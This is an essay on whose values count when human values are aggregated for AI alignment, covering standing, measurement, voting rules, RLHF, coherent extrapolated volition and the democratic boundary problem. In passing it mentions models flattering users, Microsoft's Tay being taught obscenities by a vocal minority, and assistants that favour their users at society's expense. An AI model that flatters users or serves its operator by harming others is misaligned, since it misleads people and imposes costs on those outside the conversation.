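# Who Counts When Human Values Are Aggregated for AI Alignment

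## What it means to aggregate values, and who can be left out

Value aggregation combines many people's values into a single guide for action. Elections do this, and markets do it in their own way. Several proposals for AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people want them to) would have a machine do it too, so that a small group of programmers doesn't decide how the machine treats everyone else. Such a scheme needs a set of people whose values it combines. The machine's decisions will usually affect many others outside that set, including people nobody consulted, animals, and future generations.

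In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) asks how fast a self-driving car should travel. A faster car gets its occupants there sooner, but almost everyone else benefits from a slower one, which uses less energy and harms the environment less. Baum cites a test in which the energy efficiency of autonomous vehicles varied by 13% per mile depending on their programming, a difference that would add up across a worldwide fleet. Designers who don't want to impose a speed could have the car learn its driving style from whoever sets its drive mode. It would then learn only from people inside the car, so it would tend to go faster and pollute more than the people who live with the pollution would like. An owner who likes driving dangerously could also pass that on to the car, putting anyone nearby at risk.

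Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, where an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, where it takes account of everyone it affects. The car has not malfunctioned, but it is only directly aligned. The gap between the two kinds of alignment consists of externalities, which are uncompensated effects on people who never agreed to them. Software assistants can fail in the same way. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists as one form of misalignment a system that favours its user at society's expense, for example by helping the user dominate others.

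### Three decisions before the machine can start

Baum argues that anyone who builds an AI on society's values must first decide who has standing, how to measure each person's values, and how to combine them. Any of these decisions can leave a group out.

A person has standing if their own values are entered directly into the aggregation, and anyone with standing is a member. In the car, the occupants are members. Everyone else belongs only to the affected group, the people whose lives the decisions change whether or not anyone consults them. The term "standing" comes from law, where it means the right to take part in a case. In economics, Whittington and MacRae (1986) complained in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis* that analysts paid too little attention to whose benefits they were counting, and gave foreigners, fetuses and criminals as hard cases. A later framework, *Standing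 in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, adds that an analyst must also decide which of a person's preferences count, so some of what a member cares about can still be left out.

Before measuring anyone's values, a designer has to decide what to measure. The simplest candidate is a preference, which ranks one option above another. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates revealed preferences, which an observer infers from behaviour, from informed preferences, which the person would have if rational and well informed. (Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that acts where humankind's idealised wishes agree, is about the most extreme version of the informed kind.) A person's interests are what is good for her, whether or not she wants it. A cigarette satisfies a smoker's preference but damages her interests. Values concern what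 is good or bad and what ought to happen. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call preference a "thin" concept because it records that a person ranks one option above another, but not why. Values such as honesty or health supply the reason, and without it a designer can't easily tell what the person would want in a new situation.

How values are measured matters even when the group has only one member. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that learns from a questionnaire about how she ought to drive will save energy. Both methods are technically simple, and each has some claim to capture her true view. The problem is worse in research on how people weigh the future. Baum cites a review of 41 studies in which measured discount rates, the rates at which people mark down later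 gains and losses, ran from −6% to infinity. Much of that spread seems to come from the method of measurement. An infinite rate gives the future no weight, so a designer who picked the wrong survey could exclude later generations without intending to.

Social choice theory studies aggregation rules, which turn individual views into group decisions. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters and three options.

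| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and transfers its six ballots to the next choice on each. A then beats B by 12 to 11. The ranked pairs method uses head-to-head contests. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which forms a cycle, so the method discards the result with the narrowest margin (A over B) and B wins. Every voter here has standing and every ballot is accurate, yet the nine voters who put B first get their favourite under ranked pairs and their last choice under instant runoff.

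A better rule cannot remove this problem entirely. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that only a dictatorship satisfies four mild-looking conditions. The rule must work for any set of individual rankings, produce a complete and consistent group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, and rank any two options using only people's preferences between those two.

Chatbot training already involves such a rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a scoring program called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to score well. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that when the raters really disagree, fitting the reward model becomes preference aggregation, whether or not anyone intended it. With unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible model, the standard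 method ranks answers exactly as the Borda count would, which favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Developers often go further and reduce each comparison to the majority's verdict before training, so the training data look the same whether 49% or 1% of raters dissented. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), which models stakeholders as voters and an AI system's outputs as candidates, observes that many systems give the voters no way to express a preference at all.

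### Why aggregate at all

Baum finds three justifications for aggregating values. The first is procedural fairness, which holds that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, so designers should not impose their own ethics. The second is abstention, where designers who would rather not work through ethical questions leave them to society. The third is the wisdom of crowds, the hope that many people together will arrive at a better ethics than one person would.

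The fairness and crowd-wisdom arguments for aggregating values conflict. Claiming that the crowd does better requires a standard of "better", and using the crowd's own view as that standard would be circular. The standard has to come from an ethical view chosen in advance, but procedural fairness forbids imposing such a view. Conitzer and colleagues similarly cite fairness, accuracy and wider buy-in as reasons to aggregate. Their accuracy claim mostly avoids Baum's objection because it concerns questions of fact, where the standard is the truth, but this defence does not extend to questions of value.

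Seth Baum argues that a designer cannot leave the AI to decide whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them, because somebody has to set up the procedure before it can run, including any vote on who gets a vote. Kevin Baum, a different author, and Marija Slavkovik develop the point in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (2025). They distinguish moral aggregation, which weighs the considerations that bear on a choice, from social aggregation, which combines different people's judgements about it. In their example, a moderation system must decide whether to remove "Napalm Girl", the wartime photograph of a naked child. The considerations include protecting children, the picture's historical importance and its place in the public domain. Counting the considerations in favour of each option gives one for removal and two for keeping the picture up, but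 letting a single decisive consideration settle each option's score produces a tie.

A designer who doesn't want to choose between those weighings can ask the public, but must then decide which public to ask, how to collect its opinions and how to combine them, which are moral choices too. Baum and Slavkovik conclude that social aggregation moves moral aggregation to another step, often one where it is harder to see. Their example also shows, perhaps by accident, that moral aggregation can leave out an affected person as easily as a vote can. The child in the photograph, Phan Thi Kim Phúc, is a living private individual. The worked example lists "photo of a living person" among its possible factors but then scores the options without it, presumably for brevity.

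Procedural fairness seems to hold up best of the three reasons, and it counts against considering only the car's occupants, since the pollution affects other people too. Baum accepts it only in a weakened form. An AI with worldwide effects affects huge numbers of people who never interact with it, and some of them, such as future generations, have no way to express their values.

### Four things that inclusion can mean

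People who say that a scheme "includes" a group may mean any of four things: that the group has standing, that the scheme measured the group's values accurately, that those values carry enough weight to affect the result, or that the result protects the group by not sacrificing its important interests. A group can meet one of these conditions without meeting the next.

People who have lived with deprivation may have standing and still have their values measured inaccurately. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that someone with few opportunities and little hope may become reconciled to having little, and so come to want less. An AI that learned from such a person's choices would count them fully, but hardship would already have distorted those choices. Measuring the values of other beings can be harder still because, as Baum notes, a cow could not fill in a survey even if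 it had standing.

An aggregation process can record people's values accurately and still give them little or no weight. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that some people dislike AI that imitates a human or seeks a relationship with its user. They can state this preference clearly, but the study warns that averaging may drown it out. It treats the flattery found in most models as confirmation, which is a bit of a stretch, because flattery could have other causes in training. Microsoft's chatbot Tay is a clearer example. Tay updated its behaviour with each interaction, so the people who wrote to it most had the most influence, and a vocal minority taught it obscenities that many others did not want. Someone who sent Tay one polite message was included, and Tay received their exact words, but the message had no practical effect.

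Giving a group weight still does not guarantee it protection. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a pool of raters who judge whether answers are harmful, most of whom do not notice antisemitic tropes. Jewish raters in that pool might have the same weight as anyone else, and their objections would lower an offending answer's average score somewhat, but the answer could still pass. Extra weight helps up to a point. Each US state has two senators whatever its population, for example, which was meant to protect small states. But even a group with extra weight can lose a vote, whereas a group with a veto can block a result the majority wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a veto for copyright holders, whom a majority of users might otherwise outvote because they enjoy reading copied stories.

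### Standing and indirect inclusion

A being can be protected without having standing. In almost every country, young children cannot vote, but many benefit from decisions adults make. About a quarter of humanity is under 15, and Baum suggests that leaving children out of an AI's value-learning might not make a huge difference as long as their parents are included, because parents invest so heavily in their children's success. Under this kind of indirect inclusion, a being counts only to the extent that members care about it. Whittington and MacRae would have called some such arrangements standing, since they use the word to cover representation by people one did not choose. The narrower use distinguishes having standing from being protected only because members care, though the two can look the same from outside.

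Suppose an AI maximises the total satisfaction of a group's members. Each member's satisfaction starts with a weight of one, however others feel about them, while non-members count only through how members feel about them. If a child is not a member but both her parents are, and each parent's satisfaction depends on hers half as much as on their own, her weight is a half plus a half, the same as a member's. An orphan whom no member thinks about has a weight of zero. A person whom the members hate may have a negative weight, in which case the AI raises the total by making that person worse off.

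Future people can be left out when only the values of living people are aggregated. Baum cites the economist Stephen Marglin, who treated it as self-evident that a democracy acts only on the wishes of its current members. Those members may care about their descendants. Gabriel grants that an AI aligned with the living would then show some concern for future people, but expects this concern to weaken for more distant generations. He would rather base the case for considering future people on their own intrinsic value.

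Even unlimited concern for other people does not quite substitute for giving them standing. Korinek and Balwit note that direct alignment considers other people only as far as the operator is altruistic. If the operator is perfectly altruistic and weighs everyone's welfare equally, direct alignment would seem to produce social alignment too, as long as the operator is right about what others want. If the operator's belief is wrong, or if others change their minds, the operator becomes, in Korinek and Balwit's word, a "dictator", and people without standing have no procedure for correcting the mistake.

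Indirect inclusion also depends on what the designers measure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish welfare preferences, which concern only a person's own welfare, from all-things-considered preferences, which include moral and social concerns. A scheme that collects only welfare preferences gives outsiders no weight, however much its members care about them. The fast-driving environmentalist, for example, cares about the people who live with the pollution and says so on a questionnaire, but her concern doesn't appear in her driving log. Those people count in the car's decisions only if she cares about them and the manufacturer chose to use the questionnaire.

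## How coherent extrapolated volition chooses its members

Coherent extrapolated volition counts the wishes of every living human being and nobody else. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as the goal for a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person and able to rewrite its own code. He thought a project could solve every technical problem of building such a machine and still ruin the future by giving it a bad task. He suggested that the machine work out what people would want if they had more knowledge, could think faster, were closer to the people they wish to be and had grown up further together, and that it act where those wishes agree. The people whose wishes it works out form the extrapolation base.

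He warned at the time that he might scrap the idea within a year, but he didn't. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a reference article that he and others last revised in 2023, still treats CEV as the ideal target, though not for anyone's first attempt. It recommends starting with a more limited machine that carries out a bounded task, and offers CEV as something everyone in a project could agree to try with the next machine.

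### Extrapolating one person

Yudkowsky begins with an example in which Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred wrongly guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box. Someone who knows the diamond is in box B would not help Fred much by giving him box A, because he only wants the box for the diamond. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request for box A his decision, and uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Extrapolating Fred's volition means working out what he would choose if he knew and understood more.

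Missing facts are the simplest case. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks might also, after another week's thought, see an easier way and prefer it. Becoming more the person one wishes to be is harder to model. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve, claiming that Steve hurts people and must be stopped. In fact, Fred hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow this hatred. If a Fred with less hatred would find the plan horrifying, Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

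The machine must check whether Fred wants a given desire to count before counting it. In cost-benefit analysis, the analyst chooses which desires to count, but here the choice should depend on Fred's own ideals.

"Grown up farther together" means that the machine has to extrapolate people's interactions as well as their separate minds. Yudkowsky doesn't want to model the Fred who would emerge from years alone in a padded cell, because people predictably change one another, and some of what makes them kinder comes from living and arguing with others. The machine can ignore influences that people would judge not worth following, such as the most appealing possible trash-talk television. The choice of members may therefore matter before the machine combines anything, although Yudkowsky doesn't draw out this consequence. Fred could end up wanting different things if he grew up farther with all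 of humanity than if he did so with only his own village.

### How far to trust the result

If Fred comes from a remote island where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence, working out what he would want from a superintelligence means imagining him after years of education, and different imagined versions of him might reach different views. Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of these difficulties, and he expected to replace them with better ones.

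Spread is unpredictability. Fred might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would turn down a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present Fred. At short distance, he would readily agree once he heard it explained. At medium distance, as with the wish to spare Steve, he would need long education and argument, after which the wish would seem obvious. At long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

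Yudkowsky would mostly let people act on what they think someone else would want on reflection only when it is close to what that person says they want. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, others should accept his decision, because people guess badly at what others would want on reflection and are too fond of interfering for others' own good. Yudkowsky does not apply this limit to the machine. In his view, a genie would be little better than a murderer if it warned Fred that a wish was deadly and then granted it because Fred told it to stop arguing.

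So a member of CEV can protest sincerely and still not change what the machine counts as his wish. Yudkowsky expects that people's decisions will come to match their volitions as they learn and mature, and that direct voting would then take over. Until then, a group whose extrapolated wishes differ greatly from its stated ones may feel that CEV does not represent it.

### Combining the wishes

Once the machine has a volition for each member, it measures how far those volitions cohere. Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement among many volitions that have little muddle or spread, without strong disagreement from others. Coherence increases with the number of people who agree and with how strongly they feel or how settled their view is. Disagreement lowers it, more so when more people disagree, but muddled opposition lowers it less. Ten percent of humanity with a strong, clear preference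 might therefore counter 60% with a minor, muddled one.

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper gives no formula for weighing the strength of a preference against the number of people who hold it. If the two were multiplied, each person in the 10% would have to care more than six times as much as each person in the 60% for the 10% to prevail. Voting rules such as the Borda count use only rankings, so they can't take that difference into account. CEV can, but it needs a common scale for comparing the strength of different people's feelings, and the paper doesn't supply one.

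Yudkowsky has some reasons to expect more agreement than today's politics suggests. Some disagreements come from factual mistakes, which better knowledge would correct, and others from impulses that people would rather not have. Hatreds also tend to cancel out, because two groups that hate each other want opposite things, while people who wish everyone well, as Gandhi did, want the same thing.

The AI should mostly leave things alone where people's wishes still diverge. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want to stop a machine from turning them into paperclips, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should therefore stop the machine and let people choose their own toppings. If volitions turn out too chaotic to extrapolate at all, Yudkowsky wants the attempt to fail visibly and safely, with the AI calling a programmer or shutting down instead of guessing.

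The machine needs less consensus to prevent something than to bring it about. It needs relatively little to avoid one narrow disaster, and a great deal to steer everyone into one specific future. Muddle, spread and distance also weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's far-off future selves will value cheesecake, for reasons nobody today could follow. Yudkowsky would not want the machine to fill people's lives with cheesecake on that evidence, but he would want it to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

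This asymmetry gives a group of members more power to block an outcome than an ordinary vote would, but less than a veto. Outsiders lack that power, so a small group probably loses more by being excluded from CEV than by being excluded from a plain average.

### A starting point that can rewrite itself

The power to block may not last, because CEV is only what Yudkowsky calls an initial dynamic, the process that the machine runs first. It is mainly meant to find out what humanity would want to run instead, which might be a better way of extrapolating volitions, a constitution, a legislature or no AI at all. Yudkowsky wanted the process to be able to replace itself so that programmers, who make mistakes, wouldn't have to get everything right the first time.

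Yudkowsky rejected a machine that grants each individual's extrapolated wish. A collective process can choose to become an individual one, but once each person's volition governs only that person's affairs, nobody can change the rules for how people interact. Any mistake the programmers made in those rules would be permanent.

Two days after first writing the essay, Yudkowsky noticed that his rules about coherence got in the way of rewriting the initial process, and he left both the rules and the correction in the final text. The rules favour compromise, so if they also governed the rewriting, people who wanted to get rid of compromise would have to compromise about it, and the programmers' first draft would be very hard to replace. He therefore reclassified the rules as features that a good future society might adopt, and suggested that a sufficiently strong win should be able to rewrite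 the initial process outright. A minority could then lose its power to block when the members decide what comes next, which is when that power matters most.

The initial members also decide who joins later. Yudkowsky would start from "humanity's billions as they exist today" and let the majority choose whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees in the following round. The initial membership is therefore provisional, but those excluded from it have no part in deciding whether it changes.

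### The case for counting every living human

Yudkowsky argues for a wide base on the grounds that the programmers are ordinary people who happen to have the job, so they deserve no larger vote than anyone else. They can't avoid influencing the outcome, but they can choose whether to enter their own moral principles or refer the question back to humanity. Entering their own principles would in effect give them the only vote.

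A panel of unusually wise and kind people would not solve the problem of whom to include, because the programmers would have to define "wise" and "kind", and Yudkowsky calls that taking over the world by proxy. If even the wisest people alive are not wise enough, the machine will have to extrapolate them further, so it may as well extrapolate everyone.

This seems a good argument against privileged programmers, but it doesn't establish who "everyone" is. The programmers would have no special privilege if equal votes went to all Americans, all mammals or all humans who have ever lived. Yudkowsky himself imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the America of 2000, some of them appalled that federal law had overruled white voters on whether black people were people. He means this as a warning against giving the past a veto over the future, but it also shows why the choice of members matters. Programmers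 in 1800 could have given an equal vote to everyone they recognised as a person, taken no extra weight for themselves, and still left out enslaved people.

His other argument is that, to keep the peace, a design should not give people a motive to fight over who controls it. He tests this by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled enough to build a superintelligence and careful enough to fear getting it wrong, and asking what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one. Telling him to implement the Qur'an would be useless, because he would ignore it. They need general advice that could rescue even someone as mistaken as they think he is, and they could best persuade him to take it by pointing out that he would want them to follow it too.

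Yudkowsky then asks what such people would tell him. They would tell him to extrapolate because he shouldn't trust his present self. They would like him to include only Muslims, but they know he won't, so they would ask him to include the whole world. Since only about a quarter of the world is Muslim, they would want him to extrapolate far enough for everyone else to come to agree with them, as they expect would happen.

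The reasoning has four premises:

- Each side would most like the machine to follow its own values alone.
- Neither side can give the other a reason to accept that.
- Each side could accept a rule that favours neither by name.
- Extrapolating everyone is such a rule.

All four can be true without leading to a base of all humans, because rivals can also agree to share control between themselves and ignore third parties. Yudkowsky's imaginary terrorists would subordinate women to men. They couldn't persuade him to accept a base of only men, but they could persuade a rival team that shared their view, and the two teams would then have one less thing to fight about. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether careful, well-meaning projects would find something to fight over.

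Arbital adds an argument about coordination. A Schelling point is an option that people settle on because it stands out, even if they can't negotiate. If two people each want the machine to follow their own extrapolated volition, and both need support from three onlookers, each would have to show that his volition is more likely than the other's to agree with the onlookers' volitions. At that point the onlookers might as well ask for their own volitions to count, and extrapolating everyone's volition is the Schelling point.

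Rivals can agree on CEV more easily because nobody has seen its result yet. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron but can agree on a method for finding it. The comparison is a bit generous to CEV, because an electron has the same mass whoever measures it, whereas CEV's output may depend on whose volitions go in. Arbital itself considers it unlikely that all humans share the same underlying moral questions. The argument also supports including fewer people than it seems to, since "everybody" in the story means the two rivals and the people whose support they need.

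### The dead and the powerless

Arbital includes only living people, because that is a simple way to cover everyone in the current political process. This leaves out the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote about superintelligent machines in the 1960s. Arbital accepts that Good did more for the subject than almost anyone now living, and that his values would be far less alien than an animal's. The machine can later add dead people, such as Good or the physicist Leo Szilard, if a supermajority of extrapolated volitions decides that this would be fair or kind. Those who are not added will be unable to object.

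Arbital proposes that people agree on CEV now and hold whoever builds the machine to that agreement. Anyone who helps make the agreement but dies before the machine runs will drop out of the base, as Good did, while children born in the meantime will enter it. Elderly supporters could reasonably ask for better terms because they are more likely to die before then.

Arbital would include living people who are as powerless as the dead, such as very young children, uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI, and any cryonics patients (people frozen in the hope of later revival) whom doctors could one day bring back. It gives four reasons. Ignoring powerless living people seems nastier than ignoring powerless dead ones. They will be present in the future that the machine shapes. Their relatives might take offence if the project left them out. Including them also keeps the boundary simple.

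The point about relatives is weak for an uncontacted tribe, whose relatives have mostly never heard of AI either. Presence in the future is a better reason, but it doesn't apply only to the living, because people born after the machine starts will be present too. The boundary is also less simple than it sounds if it includes frozen patients, whom the law usually counts as dead, but only those someone could revive. The remaining reason is the intuition that powerlessness is a bad reason to ignore a living person. This is convincing, but it is about fairness and would hold even if the resulting boundary were messy.

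Being included may also benefit such a tribe less than it benefits other people. Yudkowsky talks of modelling each mind in detail, but adds that the machine is really estimating the volition of a whole population, and that rough guesses about individuals might be enough for obvious emergencies. It might be 99% confident, for instance, that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposal. If it has almost no information about the tribe, it might include the tribe's wishes only as a guess based on what everyone else wants, even though the tribe counts as a full member.

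### Fairness or coalition

Arbital's reasons for where it draws the line fit two accounts of why people belong in the extrapolation base. The first is fairness, since it would be wrong to settle people's future without them. The second is coalition-building, because whoever builds the AI needs their cooperation, or at least needs them not to interfere.

Supporters of the coalition reading think their critics confuse morality with game theory. They argue that each person would ideally have the machine follow only that person's values, which already include any concern for others. People share control because they can't get sole control without a fight. On this view, leaving a being out of the base doesn't imply a judgment about how much it matters, since members who care about it can use their influence to protect it. The view therefore relies on indirect inclusion for everyone outside the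 coalition.

The texts support both readings. Yudkowsky lists avoiding a motive to fight as one aim and not hijacking humanity's destiny as another, and he says he values the lives of all six billion people then on Earth. Arbital leans further towards the coalition reading. It excludes animals partly because they don't sponsor the project, permit it or get angry about it. It relies on that reason because its other two, the risk of a mistake and the possible strangeness of animals' values, would by its own account equally allow the project's contributors to exclude the rest of humanity.

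The two readings differ on the Sentinelese, who live on an island in the Bay of Bengal and refuse contact with outsiders. The fairness reading includes them, but the coalition reading, taken strictly, gives no reason to, because they can neither help nor hinder a superintelligence project. Under the coalition reading, a laboratory that expected to succeed alone could even count only its own staff, since it would need nobody else's cooperation. Critics see this as a good reason to reject the coalition reading.

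Supporters of coherent extrapolated volition reply with a hypothetical small mob that is about to launch a machine to serve the mob's combined extrapolated volition. One member proposes letting other people in. If the rest would agree on reflection, the machine will include those people even without the proposal. If they wouldn't, nobody can force them to once the machine is running and protecting them. Outsiders therefore have to band together before the launch and press the would-be members to commit to excluding no human being.

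The outsiders' alliance has a motive to demand that every human be included, even people its own members don't care about. Alliances change, and if the Sentinelese can be left out, any ally with little power should worry that it might be next. Including a few more humans also makes very little difference to the rest, since the added people's values are unlikely to be wildly different. Including every creature with feelings is riskier because those creatures' values could be almost anything, and nobody knows exactly which creatures have feelings.

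The coalition reading does include the Sentinelese, but only because other weak people worry about being excluded too. The islanders would lose their protection if the weaker allies felt safe, if some other line looked just as firm (citizens of every state that signed a treaty, say), or if including them became a burden. Fairness protects them in all of these cases, but a principle that includes people who can't object doesn't obviously stop at the living, or at humans. "All living humans" thus seems to need both fairness to include the tribe and coalition to exclude the dead, and someone who accepted only one of the two readings would probably draw a different line.

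### Equal weight for people with unequal power

The coalition reading also makes equality hard to explain. If people have a say because the builder needs them, then those the builder needs most (AI company staff, investors and heads of state) should have a larger say. Sceptics doubt that any real negotiation would give equal weight to every person on Earth, which even most democracies don't achieve internally. *CEV*, a utilitarian critique of coherent extrapolated volition, predicts that the proposal will almost certainly never be implemented, because power politics and economics, not moral philosophers, decide how the world goes.

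Supporters of equal weight answer that a race for control could destroy the future for everyone, so agreeing on some reasonable rule matters far more than the rule's details. Simple rules are also easier for outsiders to check, and one vote for each living person is among the simplest.

A reader replying on Arbital denies that this rule stands out from the others, and imagines five claimants, each with a different weighting. The last column below shows what each weighting would mean for an uncontacted tribe.

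| Claimant | Who gets weight | Effect on an uncontacted tribe |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Every living person, equally | Full members |
| Bob | Every creature that a machine could plausibly extrapolate, equally | Members, but other animals may far outnumber them |
| Carol, who is rich | People in proportion to their current influence | Almost no weight |
| Dennis, who is old-fashioned | Every human who has ever lived, equally | Members, but the dead far outnumber the living |
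| Evelyn, who has many children | The people who would have existed in future generations | Any weight they have, they share with future people |

According to the reply, these are a tiny fraction of the plausible options, and it is doubtful that any of them is a strong Schelling point. Alice's rule still has practical advantages, since a machine could in principle study living brains. Dennis's rule would require the machine to reconstruct billions of dead people's minds from whatever traces they left, and Evelyn's rule includes future people, whose existence depends partly on what the machine does.

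Carol's rule, which weights people by their influence, is close to how the world already works, and someone who mainly wanted to avoid a fight might find it a more natural place to start. It also gets past one of Yudkowsky's safeguards against selfish advice. He offers to listen to anyone's view of what the machine should do, but only after deleting the adviser's own name from it, and Carol's rule contains no names.

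The reply adds that if CEV is meant to prevent conflict, it should by default give each person enough influence to have no reason to defect. Equal weight would drastically cut the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator, the people best able to wreck the agreement. The reply doesn't claim that the existing distribution is fair. In its example, someone becomes dictator of the world and doesn't want to be a jerk about it. That person would face justified objections both for dividing all resources equally and for leaving everything as it was.

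The answer on Arbital cited newly added sections of the article, with the caveat that they probably wouldn't satisfy the objector. Those sections respond to Bob and Dennis and give a project's contributors a final yes-or-no check on the result, but they leave Carol and Evelyn largely unanswered, so the objector probably shouldn't be satisfied.

Whether powerful people would accept equal weight depends on what they want. Someone who wants a long and comfortable life could do very well with one eight-billionth of the say in a vastly richer world. Someone who wants the whole world to be a certain way might not, because wishes of that kind compete for resources however large the total grows. If only the expected share of control mattered to such a person, a 1% chance of seizing sole control would be worth 80 million times as much as an equal vote, even if failing meant losing everything.

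Under CEV, members also get what they want wherever other people's extrapolated volitions agree with theirs, however little weight they have. If volitions mostly converge after enough reflection, a powerful researcher gives up very little by accepting the same weight as everyone else. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* takes a hopeful view even of extrapolating the volition of a single ruler with a terrible record. But convergence that strong would also weaken the case for including everyone, since the machine could reach much the same result from a few people. Equal weight matters most if extrapolated volitions stay far apart, but the powerful would then also have the most reason to refuse it.

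## Principles for deciding who should have a say

Democratic theorists use the term "boundary problem" for the question of who belongs to the group that decides. No voting method can solve it, because every method needs a list of voters first. Arrhenius (2018), in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, gives the example of Northern Ireland. The Good Friday Agreement went to referendums in Northern Ireland and the Irish Republic, while the British government acted for the citizens of Great Britain. An old-style Unionist would have preferred a referendum of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone, and an Irish nationalist would have called either one gerrymandering. Both could be sincere democrats. A referendum on who should vote wouldn't help them, because they would disagree about who should vote in that one too. Frederick Whelan (1983) concluded from this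 regress that democratic theory cannot settle disputes about boundaries.

As Baum argued, the same regress prevents designers from leaving the AI to decide who has standing. He points out that in the United States and other countries, women first got the vote because men voted to give it to them. Similarly, an AI told to ask society who should have standing has to consult somebody, and whoever it consults is already being treated as having standing. If it consults nobody and reasons from a principle, the designers chose either that principle or the process the AI used to reach it.

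Men eventually voted to let women vote, so a list of who counts can improve even if it starts out bad. But women could march, publish and argue with the men who had votes. People left out of an AI's decisions can push to be included in that way only if the designers let outsiders change the system after it starts running.

Arrhenius thinks the regress rests on Whelan's mistaken assumption that people must vote on who is affected. He treats this as a question for theory and evidence, and points out that no utilitarian thinks the right definition of well-being is whichever one would maximise well-being. He grants that reasonable people will disagree about which effects should count, and suggests that ideally everyone would vote on that one question, which is impossible in practice. This seems to answer the logical puzzle, but a practical problem remains because somebody has to apply the theory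 before the machine starts, and those who dislike the result have no neutral body to appeal to.

*The boundary problem in democratic theory* (Song 2012) defends the state as the right boundary, and states already have lists of voters. Arrhenius's counterexample is a US referendum on where to test nuclear weapons in the open air. Fallout from a Nevada test would harm only Americans, while fallout from a test near the border would harm only Mexicans. Americans, who each have an equal vote, choose the site near the border, and the Mexicans it would harm cannot vote. *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (Goodin 2024) argues that borders used to make sense because people mostly dealt with those who lived nearby, but that nearness is no longer a good guide to who affects whom. An AI system sold worldwide is a fairly clear example of something that affects people far away.

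### The people a decision affects

According to the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim of Roman law, "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". Robert Dahl gave the modern version in 1970, proposing that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to participate in that government. He thought it was probably the best general principle anyone would find, but he also described its awkward consequences. For example, a Latin American friend had told him, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections.

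Dahl was writing about governments, but many later writers extend the principle to companies and other organisations. Fung and Gray begin with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet, which brings milder weather to some countries and worse storms to others. The billionaire holds no public office, yet his decision affects more people than most laws do. A company that releases a powerful AI model worldwide may be in much the same position.

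The argument for the principle is based on self-rule, the idea that people should have some control over the decisions that shape their lives. The principle also fits ordinary judgements about whose business something is. In Arrhenius's example, the school curriculum in Waco, Texas, is none of Icelanders' business, but the teachers' use of hair spray might be if it destroys the ozone layer.

Robert Nozick objected that if four men propose to a woman, her choice greatly affects them all, yet nobody thinks the five should vote on it. Arrhenius replies that having a say need not mean having an equal vote. The suitors may plead their case, but the woman has a veto.

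David Miller's objection is harder to answer. He argues that nobody can know whom a decision affects until someone has made it. Arrhenius gives a numerical example. Group X must choose between two policies. One gives X 10 units of benefit and leaves group Y 10 units worse off, and the other gives X 5 units and leaves Y as it was. If being affected means ending up better or worse off than before, Y has a claim to take part only if X picks the harmful policy, so X would have to decide before it could know whether Y should have a say.

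Arrhenius answers that Y's claim depends on the difference between the options X faces. Y has 10 units at stake whichever policy X picks, so the circularity disappears as long as the list of options is fixed.

But somebody has to choose the options, and that choice affects who has a stake in the decision. Suppose a company is choosing between two prices for a chatbot that works only in English. A woman who speaks only Quechua has nothing at stake, because she can't use the chatbot at either price. A Quechua version would help her a lot, but it isn't one of the options. Goodin proposed in 2007 that the group with a say should include everyone whose interests might be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda", which would include her.

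The all-affected principle would bring in nearly everyone else too. Lagerspetz (2015) explains in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* that any dollar or hour spent on one thing could have gone to another, so almost everybody has some possible interest in almost every decision. Goodin accepts this, and would in principle give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world". He admits that this is impractical and treats it as an ideal to approximate.

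Lagerspetz objects that people wanted the principle to draw boundaries, and Goodin's version doesn't draw any. It also doesn't show which approximation is best. If the whole world can't make a decision, the next largest group shouldn't necessarily make it instead, because the reasons against a world vote may also apply to that group.

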